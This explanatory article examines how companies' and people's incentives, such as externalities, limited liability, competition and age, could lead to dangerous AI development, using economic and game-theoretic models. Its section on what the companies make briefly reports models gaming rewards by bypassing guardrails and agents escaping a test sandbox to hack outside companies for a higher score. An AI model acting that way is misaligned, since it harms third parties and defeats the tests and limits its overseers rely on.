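# Human incentives as a source of AI catastrophe: why people and institutions might build or use AI dangerously

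## What does it mean to say that human incentives are the danger?

According to the human-incentives account of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), the danger lies largely with the people who build and use the technology. Companies, governments and individuals may have strong reasons to take risks or do harm with AI, while most of the damage would fall on other people. Catastrophe here means harm as severe as human extinction or the breakdown of the systems that societies depend on. An AI system need not malfunction for this to happen. A more familiar account starts with an AI system that does things its makers did not intend, and writers disagree about whether the two accounts compete or are parts of the same explanation.

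OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided an example in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved its models' safety problems well enough to keep enlarging them responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves AI, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Two days later, the company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

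Pachocki did not call that particular model unsafe, and the strongest reason he saw for training smarter models quickly was defence against other people's AI. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back on its own when it had to, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had already slowed the release of one model, Astra, over cybersecurity risks. Still, he was a senior scientist who thought the whole field was close to moving too fast, and his company kept moving so as not to fall behind. Samuel Marks, a research lead at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was blunter about the motive that same week. Speaking for himself, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

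*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that, by late November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

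### What the companies make

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their engineers set up a very large network on a very large number of computers and repeat a simple adjustment step until the network performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. As a result, AI is, in Pachocki's phrase, "grown more than designed", and its makers cannot fully describe how it works. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. Mills notes that more capable models get better at gaming those rewards and will bypass a safety guardrail if cheating scores higher. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to sell access to it, hold it back, or use it internally.

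Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Given a goal, an agent runs code, uses other software and hands parts of the job to other agents, often for hours and with little human direction.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. Nobody had asked them to do this. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki writes that the agents did not try to trick people into giving them access. Training had taught them to respect that limit but not the general idea behind it.

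Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company said it had not reached this point, though by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into its products and research. The loop matters to an argument about incentives because whoever completes it first might pull far ahead of everyone else, and because humans would do less and less of the checking.

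### The argument in premises

The claim about incentives is easier to test in pieces:

1. Powerful AI can do great harm, including when it follows instructions.
2. Some people stand to gain from building or using it dangerously.
3. Those people would bear only a small part of the harm.
4. Few others can stop them.
5. So great harm may come about even from AI that does what its operators tell it to do.

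AI developers themselves support premise 1. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Some of the dangers it lists involve models that escape human control. Others involve models that do what they are told: attackers have already used AI to find software flaws and write malware, misuse in biology could do worse, and authoritarian governments could build surveillance states. These warnings deserve little weight as evidence. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, but any company in that position must by law list what might go wrong. Sceptics also suspect AI companies of advertising danger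 to make their products seem all-powerful, as Huamani (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Tests of how far models help would-be attackers, and the record of real attacks, are better evidence.

The phrase "including when it follows instructions" extends the argument beyond misaligned AI. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous only when misaligned can accept premises 2 to 4 and will still reach the troubling conclusion that people will risk an accident for gain. A technical solution to misalignment would remove that danger, but not the danger of an obedient model in the hands of someone who wants a plague or a dictatorship.

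Premise 2 is partly about money and partly about competitive position. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The gain need not be selfish. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said that its staff understand the dangers but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible if it won. The relevant evidence includes the companies' record when safety meant losing time or revenue, their reasons for automating research, and whatever is known about the aims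 of terrorists, criminals and aspiring autocrats.

Premise 3 is a claim about externalities, which are costs of an action that fall on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of the calculation. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that after a catastrophic incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that sum falls on other people. The premise applies easily to an engineered epidemic or a wrecked power grid, which the people responsible might well survive in comfort. Human extinction would kill them too, so the premise has to take a different form there. A person may weigh the possible gain against the risk to their own life and ignore the risk to several billion others. Liability law and economic models of how much danger a person will accept on other people's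 behalf are both relevant to this problem.

A dispute from early 2026 bears on premise 4 because it shows how little one refusal can achieve. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the firm a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Rivals are only one possible check, so a full test of premise 4 must also consider regulators, courts, company boards, employees and treaties, along with formal models of whether competition pushes developers to take more risk than they would choose alone.

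The conclusion includes "may" because the premises don't establish a probability. Each premise is also a matter of degree. A law that made developers pay for a large share of the damage would weaken premise 3, and an inspector with the power to halt a training run would weaken premise 4.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The vocabulary for sorting these dangers comes largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by two political scientists (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk, in the essay, is the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case. A narrower definition separates the two categories more sharply by limiting misuse to harm that someone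 deliberately uses an AI system to cause.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused a system or the system that failed. They proposed a structural perspective, which looks at the environment and incentives that shape people's choices. Structural risk is harm that incentives and competition among many actors produce, even when none of them intends it. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis that many states entered defensively into a general war. Historians still argue over that reading. If it is right, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

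The essay's test for telling the perspectives apart is how much the risk would change if one person behaved differently. Removing a malicious user's motive or access, or making an engineer more careful, considerably reduces the danger of misuse or accident. In a structural case, changing one person's behaviour barely reduces the risk, because someone else under the same pressure will do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be better to study the steepness of the slope than the skier who set it off.

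The essay gives four questions for judging whether a new technology makes the slope steeper. Does it blur the line between attack and defence, so that a cautious state looks like an aggressive one? Does it spread easily to people who would use it for harm? Does it create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all? The essay's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, that confidence would fade, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to fire first. AI could therefore help cause a war in which no AI weapons were used.

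Incentives also shape the technology, and can contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

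Because of cases like these, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. On that view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger and whether changing them would help more than other measures, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

Official documents divide the subject slightly differently. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of the science for policymakers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning broad social harms from widespread deployment. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, gives labour-market risks as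 an example. "Systemic" here refers to how widely a harm spreads, whereas "structural" refers to its cause. A malfunction confined to one laboratory, caused by staff skipping tests to beat a rival, would be structural but not systemic.

### Four states of mind

None of these terms specifies what the people involved knew or wanted, and both blame and prevention depend heavily on that. Lawyers use a scale for this, which a commenter under the *Clarifications* post sets out: intent, then a side effect the person knew would follow, then recklessness (a known chance of harm), then negligence (a chance the person should have known about), then pure accident. For AI, four states of mind can lead to disaster, and the last is not on the lawyers' scale.

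Someone who intends harm wants the damage itself or something it will bring. An example is a sect that uses an AI model to help make a pathogen it plans to release in a city.

A knowing gambler sees a real chance of disaster, does not want it, and goes ahead for the prize. An example would be a chief executive who sees a one in twenty chance of losing control of the next model and orders the training run anyway, to beat a competitor to market. Some real estimates of the danger from AI are higher. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. These figures cover AI as a whole, so they are little guide to how much risk any one training run adds. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and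 worries about successors that emerge from recursive self-improvement, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Negligence is failing to see a danger that a competent person in the same position would have seen. A power company is negligent if it gives an AI agent control of its switches and never tests what the agent does when its instructions conflict. Outsiders can find it hard to tell negligence from gambling. The *Clarifications* post attributes the Uber crash partly to incompetence, but a commenter replies that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe and chose to look good instead.

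The remaining possibility is that people act reasonably within a bad structure, each doing what a sensible and decent person might do given what everyone else is doing. For example, two nuclear powers might each let AI handle their first response to an attack because each fears that the other's machines will react faster. A false alarm could then start a war that neither government wanted.

People in the industry disagree about whether the same decision is a gamble or reasonable conduct. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic had defended its own decision in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive justified the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic's published safety rules,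 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describe a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Which description fits depends on what would have happened if the company had stopped. Carrying on may be defensible if a rival would have built the same model with fewer precautions, but it was a gamble if the rival was well behind or would have slowed down too. Every competing company can believe it is the most responsible, though they cannot all be right. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared looked likely enough to prepare for but had "not yet arisen".

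## Why would anyone accept a risk that is bad for everyone?

A company with no rivals could still have good reasons to take a risk that nearly everyone else would refuse. Suppose a firm far ahead of its competitors is deciding whether to skip the last few months of safety tests on a new model. Its owners would receive the extra revenue from launching early. If the launch ended in disaster, most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the firm and had no say in the decision. That damage is an externality, and it can lead the firm to take too much risk even if nobody there is malicious or careless.

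### What a disaster costs the firm that causes it

Courts can correct an externality by making whoever causes harm pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this fails when the harm is larger than the injurer's assets. A person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 one, because they can lose only $30,000 either way. The paper also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because it can never pay more than $100 million.

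In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do damage L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm with assets y cannot pay more than y, so if it cares only about money it minimises x + p(x)y instead. When y is smaller than L, the firm gets back only part of what its precautions save, so it spends too little on them, and a firm with very few assets spends nothing.

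Company law also limits shareholders' losses to what they paid for their shares, which protects their houses and savings. Dari Mattiacci (2003) lists this rule, along with small assets and legal caps on damages, among the reasons an injurer may bear only part of a loss.

To illustrate how large the effect could be for an AI company, suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Suppose also that the firm is worth $1.75 trillion, within the range Nolan reported for Anthropic's expected listing, and that skipping the tests earns it $10 billion but raises the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

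Totals like $100 trillion depend on putting a money value on deaths, as governments do when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure reflects the value of small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, removing the danger is worth $14.20 to each of them. At $14.2 million per death, $100 trillion corresponds to about seven million deaths.

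| | Society as a whole | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 trillion | $1.75 trillion at most |
| Expected loss from the extra 0.1% | $100 billion | $1.75 billion at most |
| Gain from skipping the tests | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result | $90 billion worse off | at least $8.25 billion better off |
| Largest extra risk worth taking for that gain | 0.01% | 0.57% |

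The firm would accept 57 times as much risk as society would for the same $10 billion. It also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller once the damage exceeds $1.75 trillion, since a $2 trillion catastrophe and a $100 trillion one would both wipe it out.

The table leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If an early launch gave the public more than $90 billion in extra benefits, such as faster medical research, skipping the tests would be worth it for society too. The firm might therefore make the right choice, but it couldn't tell from its own accounts whether it had.

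Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, has changed position on how much of the problem comes from limited assets. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout's 2024 paper, treated limited assets as a central difficulty because a liable party's solvency usually limits what it pays. Trout (2025) then asked, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups probably could not. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that limited assets were not the industry's most important distortion.

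That conclusion fits accidents costing $20 billion better than catastrophes. A firm worth $1.75 trillion could pay for such an accident in full, so its incentives would be roughly right, and the gap in the table would appear only for much larger disasters. Trout also argues more broadly that Shavell's model leaves out future profits and everything that money cannot measure, because it assumes that a decision-maker cares only about the money it has now. Trout guesses that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

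### What the people inside stand to gain

Owning shares is the simplest personal motive. Shares have no upper limit on their value and cannot fall below zero, so they reward gambles that have a large potential gain. Someone who owns 0.1 per cent of the firm in the example gains $10 million if it skips the tests, but takes on a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a stake worth $1.75 billion. That is an expected loss of $1.75 million.

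The real prize could be far larger than $10 billion. *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AI that could replace people, points out that replacing even a fraction of human labour would bring in trillions of dollars a year. Amodei gives a similar figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's description of "the trap", in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. Quartz replied that Amodei is "also standing in it, collecting revenue". Both points can be true, and an executive's admission that money distorts judgment in his own industry is better evidence than the same charge from a critic.

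People can also gain status or satisfy their curiosity through AI work whose danger everybody shares. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an engineer who gets money, "cool toys" and respectful meetings with important people. A researcher who solves a famous problem also enjoys the discovery personally.

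Some people have ideological reasons. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* quotes a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if someone stopped that AI from existing. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that some developers want to make a great deal of money and some want to usher in a new species, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Andreessen was stating his own view, but Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares all want AI development to stop, so they are describing the motives of people they oppose.

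People who believe they are safer than their rivals, as Coxon described Anthropic's staff, can feel that building a dangerous system is a public service. A related form of overconfidence doesn't depend on having a rival. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups, and self-selection would make it worse. If a hundred equally able people estimate the danger of a project and only the five most optimistic want to run it, its leaders will sincerely believe the project is less dangerous than most informed people think.

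### How much risk would a careful planner accept?

A decision-maker who weighed everyone's interests equally would still take some risk, because giving up AI also has a cost. The economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asked how much. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper. He imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for as long as it seems worthwhile. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner should keep going as long as

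δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain. The size of the population cancels out, because everybody shares both.

Jones estimates v from the risks Americans already take for money. They value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the loss is 6 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner goes ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The difference between them matters because it changes the right decision, and experts cannot tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent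 one.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and another year of life means more, so v rises until the condition fails. In one version of the model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the planner in this version runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. In another version, well-being cannot rise above a fixed level, however rich people get. Under Jones's middle setting for that version, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent.

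The planner would accept a much higher risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Jones also considers a one-off gamble, in which the planner either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk at once or does without it. With the same ceiling on well-being, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the limit for 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Avoiding death by disease directly offsets the risk of death by AI, whereas extra consumption adds less and less to well-being.

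The model is evidence against greed as a simple explanation. Jones notes that if people differ only in wealth, the rich should be more cautious about their own lives than the poor. Under his middle setting, someone who consumes 100 times the American average values a year of life at 699 times their annual consumption. For a further 10 per cent of growth, they should accept a risk of only about 0.014 per cent. A billionaire who accepts much more than that either wants something besides consumption or believes the danger is very small.

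Jones leaves out some things that would make the planner more careful. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse. He also does not let the planner wait while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added that option in an extension of the model, and in August 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden cases in which pausing was best.

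### Age, impatience and the unborn

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the idea that AI might lengthen lives. He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be in the interest of people alive today, and deliberately leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He thinks Russian roulette is a poor comparison, because people who refuse to play it survive, whereas everyone alive now will die anyway without better medicine.

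In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

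Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. Safety research lowers the risk each year, but people die in the meantime, so the best launch date for a person depends on how many years they have left. The table below uses his formula with risk falling by 10 per cent a year. The middle row gives his own results, and the other two apply the formula to people who are older or younger than average.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
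|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | about 4 months |
| 40 | about 8 months | about 9 years |
| 60 | about 4 years | about 13 years |

Two people with the same beliefs about AI can therefore disagree about a launch just because they differ in age. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

Time preference, the tendency to care less about things the further off they are, usually makes people more cautious about launching superintelligence, because the danger comes at launch and most of the reward comes centuries later. If a person discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for the average person grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Time preference has the opposite effect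 if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, because waiting then delays the improvement.

Concern for future generations can lower the acceptable risk much further. Bostrom's simplest model can easily be extended to someone who values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of their own life, and who assumes that humanity will survive if nobody launches. The highest risk this person would accept falls from 97 to 49 per cent. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, it falls to 9 per cent. But in Jones's model, a planner who gives the future more weight accepts less risk only when AI brings wealth without longer lives. When AI also halves the death rate, the planner may accept far more, because future generations would live longer too. In one of Jones's examples, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

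Most of the criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about its leaving out future people. One commenter argued that this assumption settles the answer in advance, because if only the present generation counts, and only AI can save it from death, then of course humanity should gamble. Others pointed out that living people want their children to be happy and the world to go on, so even a calculation for existing people should count those wishes. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, and that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for people who might live centuries from now. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not persuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", although his age, which he gives as 58, should make him keener than most on an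 early launch.

The critics are right that the 97 per cent figure alone cannot guide policy. Bostrom draws no firm policy from it, and his rough practical advice is to reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. But his model helps explain how a person who is neither greedy nor suicidal could accept a very large risk of extinction, and why an old or sick person might accept more risk than the young would want.

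### How an organisation takes risks its members reject

The discussion so far has assumed a single decision-maker, but a frontier developer employs thousands of people. Ordinary management can lead a group to take a bigger risk than most of its members would choose, even if no one gives a reckless order. The following examples are hypothetical.

Suppose a manager will receive a bonus if a model ships this quarter. If she delays the launch for more tests and they find nothing, she misses her target and has nothing to show for it, whereas a launch that goes well makes her look decisive. If each launch had a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, a company could ship 20 models and have a 98 per cent chance of seeing none. It could spend years promoting managers who cut corners over more cautious ones without learning that the managers it promoted had bad judgment. The Uber engineers who switched off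 their car's emergency brake worked under similar pressure.

Dividing up the work can hide the total risk. Suppose a company forbids any launch with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and seven teams each check one part of the system. Each team finds a separate risk of 0.2 per cent in its part and approves it. Together the risks come to about 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the limit. The launch can still go ahead because nobody was assigned to add up the risks, even though every team followed the rule and perhaps every member would have voted against launching.

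Each person in a company also feels less responsible as it grows. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an engineer who may expect AI to kill everyone and still think that her own work hardly affects the odds. Suppose that her resignation would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. At the official value of a statistical life, that reduction is worth about 14 cents to her, much less than a day's pay. Across eight billion people, the same reduction saves 80 lives on average. If she considers only the danger to herself, she stays, and thousands of her colleagues can reason the same way.

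Some worried employees resign, as Coxon did. But an employee who leaves gives up pay and influence, and the company can hire someone less worried.

### Developers would die too

Human extinction would kill the people who run AI companies and their families too, which is a serious objection to the idea that they would risk it for money. Few executives would knowingly accept a 50 per cent chance of their own death for a bigger fortune. Jones's model even suggests that the very rich should be unusually careful.

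Fear of death limits the risk that a developer will accept, but the public's limit may be much lower. In the earlier example, a person who owns 0.1 per cent of the firm would gain $10 million from skipping the tests. Suppose the danger is instead extinction, and he values his own life at $1.42 billion, 100 times the official American figure. If he thinks only of himself, he should refuse any extra risk above 0.7 per cent, about one in 140.

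If each of eight billion lives is valued at only a tenth of the American figure, to allow for lower incomes elsewhere, the total is about $11 quadrillion. For the public, a gain of $10 billion would then justify an extra risk of about one in a million. Even if the public gained 100 times as much as the firm, the limit would be about one in 11,000. Most people care about more than their own survival, which can close some of the gap between the risk a decision-maker would accept and the risk that makes sense for the public, but the public would then be relying on the character of whoever was in charge.

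Self-preservation offers even less protection against smaller catastrophes. If a disaster killed seven million people at random, any one person's chance of dying would be less than one in a thousand, and it might be lower still for an executive with money and advance warning. Self-preservation also does not restrain people who are sure their system is safe.

Fear of death gives some developers a reason to launch sooner. Someone in their late seventies who believes that superintelligence would cure ageing may have about ten years left to benefit from it. Bostrom's formula, counting only the person's own lifespan, implies that they should launch at once even at a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, while a 20-year-old with the same beliefs should want to wait about four years.

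## Does competition push developers past the risk they would choose alone?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two frontier developers said they would like AI to move more slowly than they expected. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that." On another panel, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Both men insisted that they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" between rivals.

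Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Hassabis's answer fits a trust dilemma just as well, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it isn't sure. An agreement to slow down needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone who signs it would gain by cheating, whereas reliable information about the other side may be enough in a trust dilemma.

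*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers set their own estimate of the chance of doom, which helps determine which game the companies are playing. A company that thinks disaster very unlikely may want to race whatever its rivals do, while one that thinks it likely may want to stop as long as its rivals do too. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of both cases, using numbers chosen to illustrate an argument rather than measured at real companies. The models are therefore more useful for explaining what would cause a race than for predicting how bad it would be.

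### A race between skill and caution

The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is a single-round race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level. The other teams' precautions don't affect the danger.

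A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway and cutting precautions could only hurt it. Competition therefore causes all the danger in the model. The model doesn't cover the lone firm in the earlier example, which skipped its tests for revenue while other people bore the risk.

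With rivals, each team settles on a safety level from which it would gain nothing by moving, given what the others have chosen. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

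s = µ / (en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 per cent risk of disaster. If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams compensate by taking more risk. In the two-team case, a team with capability c now chooses a safety level of s = c/2. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

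If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety that gives the other team no reason to overtake it. If Δ is 0.3 and the enmity e is 1, for instance, the leader's safety is 0.3. The runner-up could catch up only by dropping every precaution, and it would then cause a disaster if it won. Two teams are often closely matched, so the average risk is 52 per cent.

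The table gives the risk of disaster in that example and in two variations, using the paper's formulas with µ = 1.5 throughout.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Their own only | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Greater enmity between teams makes losing worse for them. Knowing how capable the teams are is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether doing so would help.

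More knowledge and more teams can sometimes lower the risk. When enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the last column shows. Adding teams can also make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five teams is more likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

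The developers in this model all act at once. Real developers watch one another for years and can change their minds, so each has a chance to influence what the others do.

### When would a racing firm stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two firms that improve their technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any moment but cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development creates a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rises as the leading technology advances. Only development is dangerous, so the hazard falls to zero once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from the technology they have already built.

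At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage by which a little more AI development would raise its future profits against the chance that it would lose them all. It should continue only while the percentage gain is larger than that chance. Competition distorts this comparison because each firm counts the customers it would win if it pulled ahead while its rival stood still. But the rival is also advancing, so neither pulls ahead.

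One of the paper's examples illustrates how much competition can raise the risk. Better technology raises the value of what a firm sells at a rate of 30 per cent per period, while the hazard starts at 20 per cent per period and climbs steadily. If the firms could bind each other to a common limit, they would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop when the hazard reached 30 per cent. By the paper's formulas, that would happen after about one period, with a 22 per cent total risk of disaster. If each firm also counts the customers it could win by getting ahead, it expects its profits to grow at 80 per cent per period, and both may continue until the hazard reaches 80 per cent. That takes about three and a half periods and raises the total risk to 78 per cent.

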